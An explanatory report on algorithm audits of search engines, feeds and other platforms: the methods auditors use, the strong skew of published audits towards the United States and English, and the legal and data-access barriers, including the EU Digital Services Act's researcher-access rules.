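# Algorithm audits outside Western, democratic and English-language settings, and why there are so few

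## What an algorithm audit is and what it needs in order to work

An algorithm audit is an empirical test of an algorithmic system's behaviour or effects, meant to find problems such as discrimination, distortion or censorship. These systems include search engines, social media feeds, chatbots, and software that some governments use in policing and immigration. Auditors can rarely see inside them, so they send inputs, record the outputs and look for patterns across many trials. Most published audits concern the United States or Western Europe and use English-language material. Few concern authoritarian states or use material in Mandarin, Arabic or Hindi.

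One of the best-known audits began by accident in 2012, when the Harvard professor Latanya Sweeney searched Google for a paper she had written and saw an advertisement at the top of the page headed "Latanya Sweeney. Arrested?" She had no arrest record. As Metaxa, Park and colleagues recount in *Auditing Algorithms* (2021), she then collected the ads that Google served for more than 2,000 names of real people. A single ad could have been chance, and only the full set showed that the ads were up to 25% more likely to suggest an arrest record for a name typical of Black Americans than for one typical of white Americans.

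Social scientists had been auditing people in this way for decades. *The right to audit and power asymmetries in algorithm auditing* (Urman, Smirnov and Lasser, 2023) describes a US experiment from the early 1970s in which pairs of observers posed as couples and visited 25 apartment houses with advertised vacancies. All the couples told the same story, but white couples heard that a flat was available 80% of the time and ethnic minority couples less than half the time. Later researchers sent written applications instead of people. In a classic hiring study, fictitious résumés with white-sounding names drew 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names.

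In *Auditing Algorithms*, Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014) proposed applying the method to internet platforms and expected that this would change it. A housing audit estimates how common discrimination is among many landlords, none of whom matters much individually, whereas an algorithm audit targets one company, often a very large one, that can fight back. An algorithm audit also takes far more trials than a person could run by hand, so it requires purpose-built software.

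*Problematic Machine Behavior* (Bandy, 2021) reviewed 62 audits and sorted the problems they examined into discrimination, distortion (output that misrepresents reality), exploitation (misuse of people's data or content) and misjudgement (wrong predictions or classifications). It has no separate category for censorship, so a search engine that buried reports of a protest would presumably count as distortion.

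### Kinds of audit

*Auditing for Transparency in Content Personalization Systems* (Mittelstadt, 2016) distinguishes functionality audits from impact audits. A functionality audit examines how a system works, for example which user signals change its output. An impact audit examines what the outputs contain and whom they affect. Sweeney's was an impact audit, which established the skew but not its cause. Advertisers may have aimed the arrest wording at Black names, or Google's software may have kept choosing whichever wording drew more clicks. Outsiders mostly produce findings about impact because they cannot see the mechanism.

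Audits also differ in who conducts them, and *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) classifies them by the auditor's contractual ties. In a first-party audit, a developer tests its own product. In a second-party audit, the system's owner, operator or funder commissions outsiders and gives them access. In a third-party audit, the outsiders have no contract with the owner or operator. University labs, journalists and campaign groups typically work this way.

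It is hard for an auditor to have both access to a system and independence from the company that runs it. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) describes auditors in other industries whose judgement suffered because the audited firm had selected, paid or employed them, and findings that non-disclosure agreements kept secret. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) addresses the opposite problem, too little access, and reserves the word "audit" for examinations in which the auditor has formal access to the system. That definition makes sense in accounting, but it would exclude nearly all the published research on algorithm audits, including Sweeney's.

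Mittelstadt, who doubted that auditing was feasible at all without strong regulatory compulsion or the provider's cooperation, was too pessimistic about public-facing platforms, meaning services that anyone can use directly. *WEIRD Audits?* (Urman, Makhortykh and Hannak, 2024) found 176 peer-reviewed audits of such platforms published up to the end of 2024, and the platforms had led the experiments in only three. His doubt is better founded for deployed public systems, the algorithms that a government or public service uses to score, sort or serve people, because an outsider cannot, for example, run thousands of trial visa applications through an immigration ministry's software. Harpenau, Abbasi and Wiewiorra (2025) argue in *A cross-domain framework for auditing algorithms* that outsiders can reach meaningful findings about platforms under restricted access, but that help from the platform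 makes those findings more precise and causes easier to identify.

### The methods and what each requires

Auditors rely most on plain scraping, in which a program sends queries to a platform, or opens its pages, and saves what comes back without imitating any particular user. In the review by Urman and colleagues, 87 of the 176 studies used it. The auditor has to write code for each platform, and a small change to a site's layout can break that code, as the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, noted in *Technical methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems* (2021). Scraping public pages often requires no account, but it does require a local connection, because search engines adjust results to the location that a visitor's internet address reveals. An auditor in Zurich who wants to know what people in Nairobi see must rent a server in Kenya or find a partner there.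 The queries must also be ones that local people would type, so somebody who knows the language well has to write them.

In a sock-puppet audit, automated accounts or browsers pose as users with chosen traits, and the auditor records what the platform shows each of them. If two puppets differ only in, say, apparent age, a consistent difference in their feeds probably comes from age. Asplund, Eslami and colleagues (2020) built profiles of this kind in *Auditing Race and Gender Discrimination in Online Housing Markets* to adapt the old housing tests to the web. The review counted 48 studies that scraped while modelling particular users, a category that largely overlaps with sock puppets. The method also requires accounts, and many platforms demand a phone number for each one. Harpenau and colleagues note that this can become expensive, and where the law ties phone numbers to identity papers,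 money may not be the only obstacle. Each puppet also needs plausible habits, so one posing as an Egyptian teenager has to watch what Egyptian teenagers watch. Even a careful imitation only roughly approximates a real person.

Crowdsourced audits recruit real users instead of imitating them. The users follow instructions or browse as usual while a browser extension records what they see. The review found 32 of these audits. Sandvig and colleagues thought this the most promising design, partly for a legal reason they found absurd: US computer-crime law seemed to forbid a program from acting like a user but not to forbid paying a person to act like a program. But volunteers differ in unmeasured ways, which makes causes hard to identify, and people who agree to share their browsing are seldom typical. The Ada Lovelace Institute noted in 2021 that auditors had shown the method to work only on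 desktop computers, a serious limit in countries where most people go online by phone. Volunteers also carry the risk if they live under a repressive government.

Test advertisements work only on platforms that sell advertising. The auditor buys an ad, such as one for a job, asks the platform to show it to a broad audience, and checks the platform's advertiser statistics to see who saw it. If an ad for lorry drivers reaches mostly men although the auditor didn't target men, the delivery algorithm caused the imbalance. Ten studies in the review used the platform's own tools in this way. The auditor needs an advertiser account, a payment method that the platform accepts, and a platform that reports the relevant audience breakdown for the country being studied. Real people see these ads, so the experiment also affects what it measures.

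Code inspection is the rarest method, though it sounds like the most direct. The review found one example, a study of open-source mobile news apps. Owners treat their code as a trade secret, so an inspector needs their consent or a legal order, as well as engineers who can read the code. Even then, the inspector may learn little, because the behaviour comes from the code and the data together. Sandvig and colleagues pointed out that no one should expect to find an explicit instruction to discriminate against users who are not white. When the forum site Reddit published part of its ranking code, expert programmers disagreed in public about what it did.

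Every method except code inspection with the platform's consent also depends on some legal tolerance. Platforms' terms of service often forbid automated collection, and platforms can block accounts they catch doing it. In March 2020 a US court ruled that creating fictitious accounts on employment sites is not a crime. Auditors in other countries may have no such ruling to rely on.

An invented example shows how the requirements combine. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a search engine gives equally reliable answers about the measles vaccine in Brazil and in India. They translate one question into Portuguese and Hindi, search for both versions from both countries, repeat each search for a week to even out random variation, and count how many of the first ten results come from health authorities or hospitals. The invented averages are as follows.

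| | Sent from Brazil | Sent from India |
|---|---|---|
| Question in Portuguese | 8 | 7 |
| Question in Hindi | 3 | 3 |

If the auditor had compared only Portuguese searches from Brazil with Hindi searches from India, the result would have been 8 against 3, and the auditor could not have told whether country or language made the difference. The results for all four combinations of country and language show that language accounts for nearly all of it. The cause is still unknown. The ranking software may handle Hindi badly, or there may be few good Hindi pages on the subject. The study is complete as an impact audit because Hindi speakers get worse answers either way. It needed no accounts, but it needed an internet connection in each country, a search engine that didn't block automated queries, and two people who could judge whether the translations matched and whether an unfamiliar website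 belonged to a real hospital.

### Non-Western, non-democratic and non-English

Discussions of where audits are missing often conflate non-Western, non-democratic and non-English settings. The term WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic), which psychologists coined for the societies that supply most research samples, encourages this by combining several properties in one word.

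Japan, Brazil, India and Russia show that a country can have some of these properties without the others. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), published by the V-Dem Institute in Gothenburg, sorts the world's countries into liberal democracies, electoral democracies, electoral autocracies and closed autocracies. The two kinds of autocracy roughly match what most writers mean by an authoritarian state, one without free elections and independent courts. Japan is a rich, educated, industrialised liberal democracy, but it isn't Western, and its people search mostly in Japanese. Brazil is a Portuguese-speaking electoral democracy that writers usually place in the Global South, meaning Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia. India is an electoral autocracy with so much news and public argument in English that an auditor could study it in English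 alone, but that audit would miss most of the population. Russia is also an electoral autocracy, with a Russian-language internet and its own large search engine, Yandex.

The obstacles to an audit depend on the setting. An audit in Japan requires Japanese speakers and an ordinary budget. An audit of English-language results in India has no language barrier, but an outsider may not realize that caste or religion matters more there than the racial categories used in American studies. In Russia, even an auditor who speaks fluent Russian has to consider the risks to local partners.

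These labels also vary by index and year, so any count of audits in authoritarian states depends on which index and year are used. In the 2026 edition of V-Dem's report, Nord and colleagues moved the United States from liberal to electoral democracy and classed Hungary, a member of the European Union, as an electoral autocracy. Urman, Makhortykh and Hannak list India and Indonesia among the world's largest democracies, but the V-Dem report classes both as autocracies, with Indonesia so near the line that measurement error could change its category. In a commentary printed with the report, four of V-Dem's principal investigators call the breakpoints between categories arbitrary.

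### From finding to correction

An audit brings about change only if others act on its findings. In the usual account, publicity about a finding creates pressure, which leads the company or a regulator to correct the problem.

Sandvig and colleagues describe a case that predates the term "algorithm audit" and shows the whole sequence from biased ranking to regulation. American Airlines ran a reservation system called SABRE, which listed flights from many carriers. American's employees noticed that travel agents tended to pick the first flight on the screen, and they adjusted the ranking to favour the airline's own flights. Agents and rival airlines saw that the top result was often longer and more expensive than the alternatives. Antitrust investigations followed, and American's president told Congress that it had built the system to give its own flights preferential display. In 1984 the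 US Civil Aeronautics Board required reservation systems to disclose their ranking criteria to anyone who asked. No regulator was needed in a later case, in which the researcher Benjamin Edelman found that Google appeared to have pinned its own health service to the top of health searches. The finding drew publicity, and Google changed the results.

Each link depends on institutions that were already in place in both stories. Producing a finding takes researchers, and a university, newspaper or charity that will pay them and defend them if a company threatens to sue. Publicizing it takes a press that can print embarrassing results about a powerful firm or a ministry. Pressure comes from civil society, meaning the independent groups, journalists, lawyers and academics who can push companies and governments to act. That pressure is stronger where courts will hear their evidence, as American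 courts have long done with audit studies in discrimination cases. Competitors can also apply pressure, as the rival airlines did.

The problems an audit finds will be corrected only if the company could lose customers over them or a regulator is able to act. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, regulators need explicit legal powers to inspect, access to a company's policies and staff, money to hire data scientists, and the power to penalise platforms that obstruct independent auditors. The institute also assumes that the regulator is independent of the system's operator. If a government ordered the distortion an audit found, its own agency would have to overrule it.

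Many countries have been losing these institutions. Comparing 2025 with 2015, Nord and colleagues found that academic and cultural freedom had declined substantially in 41 countries, government censorship of the media had worsened in 44, repression of civil society organisations had worsened in 39, and the rule of law had weakened in 22.

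## How large the gap is, by country, language and platform

When Bandy reviewed the field in 2021, it seemed likely that most audits came from English-speaking countries and examined systems used there, but nobody had counted. Urman and colleagues have since done so. Of the 176 audits in their review, 100 covered the United States and three covered China. English-language material appeared in 132, and none used Hindi, which about 600 million people speak. Sixty-seven audits tested Google Search.

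They found fewer than five audits published a year before 2017, more than 20 a year from 2021, and more than 30 in both 2023 and 2024.

### How the team counted

The team searched Scopus, a large database of academic publications, with a query in English. The query matched papers that used phrases such as "algorithm audit", "algorithmic fairness" or "algorithmic accountability", or that cited any of four influential works on how to study algorithms, including Bandy's review. The search returned 3,590 records published up to the end of 2024. One author rejected 3,310 of them after reading the titles and abstracts, which left 280 for full-text review. The team excluded another 104 at that stage. The most common reason, for 50 papers, was that ordinary people could not use the audited system directly, as with police facial recognition. Others were theoretical or studied users instead of the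 system, and the team could not obtain the full text of seven.

Urman and colleagues included only audits of public-facing platforms because researchers anywhere can test Google or YouTube, so a lack of access could not explain a geographical skew. That is truer of a web search than of an app that requires a local phone number. Still, excluding closed government systems makes the numbers easier to interpret.

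Two of the authors then recorded each paper's country, language, platform, method and other features. They agreed on the method in 96% of cases, the country in 90% and the language in 80%. The language figure is weaker than it looks because about three quarters of the papers used English, so two coders who wrote "English" that often at random would agree on more than half of the papers. An earlier version of the review, *Mapping the Field of Algorithm Auditing* (2024), covered 128 papers and gives the same three percentages, so the team may not have measured agreement again after adding the newer papers. Disagreement over one paper in five could easily change a count of three or five, but it could not overturn English's lead of 132 papers to 15 over German, the next language.

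### Countries

The United States has 100 audits, followed by Germany (24), the United Kingdom (10), France (8) and Russia (7). Italy and Spain have six each, and Brazil has five. Canada, Denmark, India and Ukraine have four each, and China and Japan have three each. Egypt, Mexico, Nigeria, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia are among the countries with two, and Indonesia, Kenya, South Africa, South Korea and Turkey are among those with one.

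These figures exclude 44 papers that the coders entered as "Mixed" because the choice of countries was ambiguous, and two very broad studies, one of the whole European Union and one of 191 countries. Of the remaining 130 papers, 77% covered the United States.

A country can be counted without being the main subject of any audit. Six of the seven papers on Russia compared four or more countries. The seventh focused on Russia and examined how Google and Yandex presented an opposition voting campaign during the 2021 parliamentary election. The three papers on China are a study of health videos on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok; an experiment that the retailer Alibaba ran on its own platform; and a test of whether online maps draw international borders differently for viewers in different places. Only the Douyin study is an outside audit of a Chinese platform.

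Coverage of smaller countries is even thinner. The only entry for the United Arab Emirates comes from a study of YouTube in Amharic, an Ethiopian language, which also provides one of Saudi Arabia's two entries. Another audit, which used searches for COVID-19 conspiracy theories in English, Arabic, Russian and Hebrew, provides the only entries for Kazakhstan and the Philippines and half of those for Egypt, Iraq and Nigeria. The counts include countries on every inhabited continent, but many countries are represented only by a few searches in a ten-country comparison.

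Urman and colleagues count only three authoritarian countries with more than two audits: Russia, Belarus and China. India would be a fourth under the V-Dem classification.

### Languages

English was the language, or one of the languages, in 132 of 175 papers. German was next with 15, followed by Russian with nine and French with seven. Chinese, Italian and Spanish had five each, Dutch and Portuguese four each, Arabic three and Japanese one. These counts exclude the study of map borders, for which language did not matter.

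Dividing a language's share of the studies by the share of the world's population that speaks it shows whether auditors study the language in proportion to its speakers. A ratio of 1 means they do, and a lower ratio means they study it less than that. English accounts for 132 of 175 studies, or 75.4%, and about 18.2% of people speak it, so its ratio is 4.1. Mandarin's ratio is 0.2, with 2.9% of studies and 14.2% of people, and Hindi's is zero, with no studies and 7.6% of people. The table uses the study counts from Urman and colleagues and the speaker shares in *Mapping the Field of Algorithm Auditing*, which come from the language catalogue Ethnologue.

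| Language | Studies | Share of studies | Share of world population | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 15 | 8.6% | 1.7% | 5.0 |
| English | 132 | 75.4% | 18.2% | 4.1 |
| Russian | 9 | 5.1% | 3.2% | 1.6 |
| French | 7 | 4.0% | 3.9% | 1.0 |
| Spanish | 5 | 2.9% | 6.7% | 0.4 |
| Mandarin | 5 | 2.9% | 14.2% | 0.2 |
| Hindi | 0 | 0% | 7.6% | 0 |

By this measure, auditors study English about 21 times as intensively as Mandarin. German scores even higher than English, and Russian also scores above 1, while Spanish, a Western European language with more than 500 million speakers, scores low. The gap therefore isn't simply between English and other languages, or between the West and the rest of the world. If auditors had spread the same 175 studies in proportion to speakers, about 25 would have used Mandarin and 13 Hindi.

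Urman and colleagues also compared languages by their share of web content instead of their share of speakers, because a search engine can rank only the pages that exist, and a great many of those are in English. English makes up about 49% of web content, which lowers its ratio to 1.5. Spanish, with 6%, stays at about 0.5, and Japanese, with 5.1% and a single study, has a ratio of 0.1. Web content is a sensible baseline for measuring how much of the material that platforms rank has been tested, but speakers are a better baseline for estimating how many people might be getting bad results without anyone noticing.

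The count of zero for Hindi is a minimum, because another 17 papers covered several languages without listing them, and some may have included Hindi. The count of five for Chinese slightly overstates the field's coverage, because three of those studies compared Chinese with other languages. Only the Douyin and Alibaba studies used Chinese alone.

The balance of languages and countries hardly changed as the field grew. English appeared in 74.0% of the papers in the earlier version of the review and 75.4% in the later one, and the United States appeared in 57% in both. Chinese, however, rose from one paper to five.

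### Platforms

Most of the 176 audits study search engines (78) or recommendation feeds (55). The rest cover advertising (20), generative AI (13) and online shopping (10). Google Search is the most studied platform, with 67 audits, followed by YouTube (31), Bing (16), Twitter (14), Facebook (13) and DuckDuckGo (10). Yandex has nine, ChatGPT seven, TikTok five, Baidu (China's best-known search engine) four and Instagram, despite its popularity, two.

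Auditors can close a gap like this fairly quickly. Bandy listed YouTube among the neglected platforms in 2021, and within a few years it was the second most audited. *Mapping the Field of Algorithm Auditing* attributes this largely to alarm in the press and among campaign groups about YouTube's role in right-wing radicalization in the United States. YouTube had also mattered politically in authoritarian countries for years, as an alternative to state television, but that had not prompted the same interest.

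The only audited platforms based outside the Western democracies were Yandex, Baidu, Douyin and Alibaba. None of the studies in the review audited Weibo or VK, large social networks in China and Russia, and many of the Yandex and Baidu audits had little to do with Russia or China. Of the eight Yandex audits in the review's earlier version, three used no Russian, and the coders recorded only one as being about Russia. The three Baidu audits in that version all used searches in English, or in English and German, from the United States or Germany. The researchers had included Baidu to compare search engines on topics such as news about an American election, which is a reasonable design but reveals little about what Baidu shows its own users. The later version added a fourth Baidu audit, the only one to use searches in Chinese.

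### Auditors and the groups they study

Authors at American institutions contributed to 96 of the 176 papers. Germany follows with 32, then Switzerland (15), the Netherlands (14), Spain (9) and the United Kingdom (7). Brazil has five, and China and India have three each. Saudi Arabia, Pakistan, South Africa and Turkey have one each.

Urman and colleagues conclude that where authors are based does not fully explain which countries are audited. The United States and Germany lead both the list of author locations and the list of countries studied. But Swiss-based researchers wrote 15 papers, none of them about Switzerland, and none of the seven papers covering Russia had an author at a Russian institution. Dutch-based researchers contributed to 14 papers, and only two studies looked at the Netherlands on its own. Affiliation is also a crude measure, because it counts a Russian computer scientist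 who has moved to Berlin as German.

The groups that auditors choose to compare also reflect a focus on the United States. Of the 46 studies that examined how a system treats or portrays particular groups, 38 looked at gender, and all but a few of those treated gender as binary. Seventeen looked at age and 17 at race, and 11 of the race studies covered only the United States. Five looked at social class or income, four at nationality and three at religion. The team drew its list of attributes from the papers themselves, and the list does not include caste.

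Neighbouring fields are just as skewed towards the West. In a 2023 study cited by Urman and colleagues, Septiandri and colleagues examined papers from 2018 to 2022 at FAccT, a leading conference on fairness and accountability in computing. They found that 84% of the papers relied on Western samples, 63% relied on American samples alone, and 65% of authors worked at Western institutions. Linxen and colleagues found in 2021 that 73% of studies at CHI, the main conference on how people use computers, drew on WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) samples.

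*Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) misreports the FAccT figures as findings about platform audits. It states that a systematic review of such audits, by Urman and colleagues, found 84% Western samples and 65% Western-affiliated authors. Those numbers come from the review's background section, which describes FAccT. Many FAccT papers are not audits, and many audits appear elsewhere, such as in communication journals. The Western share for platform audits may be close to 84%, given that 77% of the audits with named countries covered the United States and others covered only Western Europe, but 84% is not a measured figure for them.

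### Errors in the count

Urman and colleagues give inconsistent counts for India. They list it among the countries with four papers, but a paragraph later they write that only three papers included it, all of them comparisons of at least four countries. The missing paper is probably a 2024 audit of Amazon in India, the United States, Germany and France, which appears in the appendix but not among the three that the text cites. The counts for Belarus also differ, with three papers in one place and four in the other.

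Both totals also omit *When the Umpire is also a Player* (Dash, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021), an audit of whether Amazon's recommendations favour products that Amazon makes itself. The researchers started a program on one product page of the Indian site, amazon.in, and had it follow recommendations until no new products turned up, which collected more than 10,000 backpacks and 5,000 batteries. They then compared the items that Amazon labelled as sponsored with those it recommended because other customers had viewed them. All the data came from the Indian site, and four of the five authors worked at Indian institutes of technology, but the earlier version of the review gives the country as "Mixed".

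India's count should therefore be about five studies, at least one of which is about India alone. That study used English, so it doesn't add to the coverage of Hindi. It is the only one of the review's three papers with authors at Indian institutions that focuses on India. The other two are the four-country Amazon study and a study of the *New York Times* in the United States.

The "Mixed" category also includes other work from outside the West, such as a study of how Yandex covered an anti-government protest and an audit, partly from a Saudi institution, of religious intolerance in Arabic-language YouTube videos. Neither is counted in the total for Russia or any Arab country. But the category doesn't contain a large non-Western literature. Of the 28 "Mixed" papers in the earlier version, 18 used English only, and many were studies of YouTube that didn't specify a country. Even if all 44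 in the later version had covered India, India would still have fewer than half as many audits as the United States.

### Audits under other names

A more serious objection is that researchers often test algorithms without calling it auditing. The Scopus query contained no word for censorship. A study of which political searches return nothing on a Chinese search engine, published as censorship measurement, would have appeared in the results only if it also used one of the listed phrases or cited one of the four listed works. Urman and colleagues likewise note that there are probably more audits of generative AI than the 13 they found, because people who evaluate chatbots use different vocabulary. The review also excluded newspaper investigations because it covered only peer-reviewed research.

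Researchers also define audits differently. For Urman and colleagues, an audit is any empirical study that looks for problematic behaviour in a system the public can use. Galdon Clavell and Magaard require a structured, independent assessment of a specific system that is in use or about to be, with documented findings. They exclude journalism, advocacy and policy mapping, which they consider valuable and more abundant, but include systems the public never uses directly. They find fewer than twenty published audits and assessments in the whole Global South over a decade. Their list includes three academic audits of commercial face and speech recognition services, tested on Indian faces and voices. None of the three appears in the review of platform audits, probably because software developers use those services, rather than the public. India's total could therefore be four, five or eight,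 depending on the definition and on who checks the coding.

A broader definition would raise the numbers for neglected countries, but it might not narrow the gap, because it would raise the American numbers too. American newspapers also investigate algorithms, and much chatbot evaluation is in English. Censorship research is the most likely exception, since it concentrates on countries that censor. Including it would probably raise the numbers for China, Russia and Iran more than those for the United States, but it would not raise them for Brazil or Kenya.

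An English-language query could miss audits published in other languages, so Urman and colleagues also searched Google Scholar and Scopus in German, French, Spanish, Italian, Russian and Mandarin. They found very few relevant papers and no empirical audits. They concluded that academic audits are published mainly, and perhaps only, in English, and that searching in other languages would not have changed their results much.

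The reply is wrong about Mandarin on at least one point. *Reconstituting News Value in the Algorithmic Context* (Huang, Shi and Chen, 2024) is an empirical audit published in a Chinese-language journalism journal from Fudan University. The researchers set up automated accounts on a leading Chinese short-video platform and measured how qualities such as timeliness, proximity and emotional tone in the recommended news varied across experimental conditions. The study is explicitly labelled an audit, with the Chinese term for "algorithm audit" in both its subtitle and its keywords. The journal is in the main Chinese citation indexes, which the team doesn't report searching. The paper may also have been too recent for the search to catch, since it came out during 2024.

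A year later Shi and Lu published a similar study in Chinese, using automated accounts to find out which news stories a short-video platform shows to users with very different interests. *News Diversity Under Algorithms* (Shi and Li, 2025) is an English-language paper that reports further experiments on Douyin. Wen Shi is an author of all three papers and of the one Douyin audit in the review. This suggests a small, active group rather than a large overlooked literature, although two Chinese-language papers are too few to be sure. There would have to be about 23 overlooked audits in Mandarin for the language's share of audits to match its share of the world's speakers. The team did not report searches in Hindi, Arabic, Portuguese or Japanese. A search in Hindi would probably add little, because Indian computer scientists mostly publish in English, but the same can't be assumed for Portuguese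 or Japanese.

All these counts stop at the end of 2024. *Empire Amplifier* (2026), an audit of whether platforms favour colonial content, still places the vast majority of audits in the United States or Western Europe, but it cites earlier literature for this and offers no new count, so it cannot show whether the proportions have changed since 2024. It mentions a handful of recent exceptions, including studies of whether recommendation systems favour American or English-language material and of how well platforms enforce their rules in less widely supported languages.

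## The view that legal risk and closed data keep auditors out

One explanation for the gap is that few people anywhere can audit a platform safely, and most of those who can work at Western universities. Urman, Smirnov and Lasser made this argument in 2023, in reply to a lecture by Christian Sandvig, one of the researchers who first proposed auditing internet platforms. Sandvig had described a contest between researchers and companies. Urman and her co-authors added that researchers differ in how much legal risk they can bear and how easily they can get data. The best-protected researchers tend to hold senior posts at prestigious Western institutions, and Urman and her co-authors argue that this helps explain what gets audited.

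### Legal risk

The risk starts with the terms of service, which have become stricter on some platforms. In 2021 TikTok allowed non-commercial scraping of its content, but by the end of 2022 it had banned all automated collection. Companies have little reason to be more generous, because a blanket ban is easier to write and enforce than a rule about who may collect what. Some companies forbid research they don't object to. One of the three authors asked a large platform for permission to collect data automatically, and the platform agreed. When the author asked for a confirmation to show a journal, the platform's lawyers advised against issuing one.

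In the United States, researchers also feared prosecution, because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law, seemed to make it a crime to break a website's terms. Sandvig challenged the law in court, and four years later, in *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), the judge ruled that creating fictitious accounts on employment sites is not a crime. But the judge based the ruling on the wording of the statute and dismissed the case without deciding whether the Constitution protects auditors. The decision doesn't stop a company from suing for breach of contract, and Sandvig pointed out that a researcher who would win such a case might not be able to afford it.

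Companies do threaten auditors. Spotify threatened researchers who had revealed its history of pirated content. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, got into a legal dispute with a New York University team over a tool that tracked the targeting of political ads. It also pressed AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group in Berlin, to shut down a study of Instagram.

Urman, Smirnov and Lasser report that universities often leave researchers to face this risk alone. In their experience, a university's lawyers usually say no to data collection, while its ethics board says the question is outside its remit. Many researchers then go ahead without approval, reasoning that everyone else does. If a company objects, a tenured professor can usually count on the university's lawyers, but a researcher on a two-year contract may not get that help, and a foreign one could lose a visa along with the job.

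After helping more than 50 scholars seek platform data, they also suspect that nationality, country of residence and the prestige of an institution can affect who gets it. When Twitter still gave academics free access, they helped many students apply. Twitter approved some applications and rejected others that were virtually identical, without giving reasons or allowing appeals. Meta gave one group the most privileged access of all, allowing it to experiment on Facebook's feed. They knew of no similar collaboration on politics outside the United States. One paper from the Meta project had 19 academic authors, all with posts at American institutions, possibly because two US-based scholars had picked the team.

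This evidence is mostly personal experience. It makes the mechanism believable, but it can't show how many audits never happened because of it.

### Who can get platform data now

Access has become harder since then. Researchers usually get data in bulk through an API, which lets a program request records directly from a platform. X, formerly Twitter, began charging for its API in 2023. In late 2025, $200 a month bought 15,000 posts and $5,000 a month bought a million, according to *Data Not Found* (2026), an index of data access by the NetLab laboratory at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro (UFRJ) and a research centre at Cambridge. Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that journalists and academics used to follow public posts, on 14 August 2024.

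CrowdTangle's replacement, the Meta Content Library, is open to researchers at universities and at non-profit organisations whose main activity is research. Reviewing an application usually takes two to four weeks but can take up to six months, according to *Meta Content Library*, a guide from the investigative journalism group Bellingcat. API users can analyse posts only inside a controlled online environment and can export only aggregated results. One of the two environments has charged fees since January 2026, as NetLab UFRJ notes.

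TikTok offers its research API only to institutions in the United States, the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland, which together have about a tenth of the world's population. Applicants also need a letter of endorsement, and Bai and Gu (2026) note in *Harnessing big data hindered by bias* that nobody outside the company knows how often it approves applications. Even approved applicants get incomplete data. In *Tiktok's Research API* (2025), AI Forensics compared the API with videos from volunteers' records and found that it could not return one in eight of them.

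YouTube is the main exception among the large platforms. It gives free API credentials to users in all the regions that NetLab UFRJ examined, although a daily quota limits large studies.

In *The World's Growing Information Black Box*, Faust and Arnaudo (2025) describe how these changes affected fact-checkers, human rights activists and civic groups. While working at the National Democratic Institute, an American organisation that supports democracy abroad, they surveyed a global network of such groups and received 28 replies. Three quarters said research on platforms had become harder. More than 85% said changes at X had harmed their work, and 75% said the same of Facebook. An Iraqi organisation had ten employees with CrowdTangle access, but Meta approved only one of them for the new library. A respondent in Taiwan couldn't connect the group's existing software to the library's closed environment,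 and one in Uganda regretted spending grant money on data fees instead of analysis. Applicants to the library also need approval from an ethics board, which most small groups, unlike universities, don't have.

The survey is small, its respondents came from one organisation's network, and only a summary has been published. The summary doesn't separate rich countries from poor ones, so it can't show whether access fell further in poor countries. The Iraqi group's experience is better evidence, because an active team lost nearly all its access at once.

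### Article 40 of the Digital Services Act

The European Union has gone furthest in forcing platforms to share data. Its Digital Services Act places special duties on platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. These duties apply to Google, TikTok and Facebook, but not to Yandex, VK, Baidu or Weibo. Article 40 gives researchers two routes to data, which NetLab UFRJ describes in detail.

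Paragraph 12 covers data that anyone can see on the platform, such as public posts. Researchers apply directly to the platform, and those at non-profit groups qualify as well as academics. They must have no commercial interest in the work, disclose their funding, keep the data secure and take only what the research requires. Some legal scholars argue that the paragraph also permits scraping when a platform's official tools are inadequate, whatever its terms of service say. If they are right, the paragraph protects auditors far better than *Sandvig v. Barr* does.

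Paragraph 4 concerns data that platforms keep to themselves, and the procedure is longer.

1. A researcher at a recognised research institution files an application through an EU portal. It must name the data, explain why it isn't available elsewhere and show how the researcher will protect it.
2. A national regulator, called a Digital Services Coordinator, decides whether to approve the researcher. The decision belongs to the country where the platform has its European base, which is Ireland for many of the largest.
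3. The coordinator sends the platform a formal request. The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes, on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that release would endanger security or trade secrets. The coordinator rules on any such objection.
4. The platform transfers the data or opens it to the researcher in a secure online environment.
5. The researcher publishes the results free of charge.

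The European Commission adopted the detailed rules for this procedure only in July 2025, so there is little experience to judge it by. Global Partners Digital's *EU DSA* (2026) objects that applicants must specify exactly which data they want without knowing what the platform holds. Researchers outside Europe also have to learn a large body of related EU law, and the main network that helps applicants lists only European members.

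Global Partners Digital confirms that applicants from anywhere in the world can qualify if they meet the conditions. But under both routes, the Act requires the research to concern "systemic risks in the Union", such as the spread of illegal content or harm to elections and fundamental rights. A university in Nairobi could therefore request internal TikTok data to study a German election, but not a Kenyan one.

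Researchers might still be able to study some neglected languages this way. Millions of people in the EU speak Arabic, Turkish or Russian, and a study of how well a platform moderates Arabic posts for users in France would seem to qualify. Its findings might well be useful in Egypt. But the Act doesn't help researchers answer many of the questions that matter most under authoritarian governments, such as whether a platform hides posts at a ministry's request.

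Researchers with a right to data haven't always received it. The index team applied to X under Article 40 in October 2025, and X rejected the application in December without giving a reason. LinkedIn didn't approve the team's request either. The team works in Brazil and Britain, which may have hurt its application, but NetLab UFRJ reports that other researchers had the same experience with X. The Commission also fined X in 2025 for failing to meet its transparency duties. TikTok still has a list of eligible countries, even though the conditions in paragraph 12 don't mention where a researcher lives.

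### Data access in the EU, the UK and Brazil

If legal rights decide who can get data, researchers should get the most access in the EU. *Data Not Found* tests this by scoring 15 platforms in the EU, the UK and Brazil, which have different rules. The UK has no working scheme for giving researchers data, although a 2025 law allows a minister to create one. Brazil has rules on election ads and, since March 2026, a law that promises academics data on how platforms affect children but doesn't specify how they will get it.

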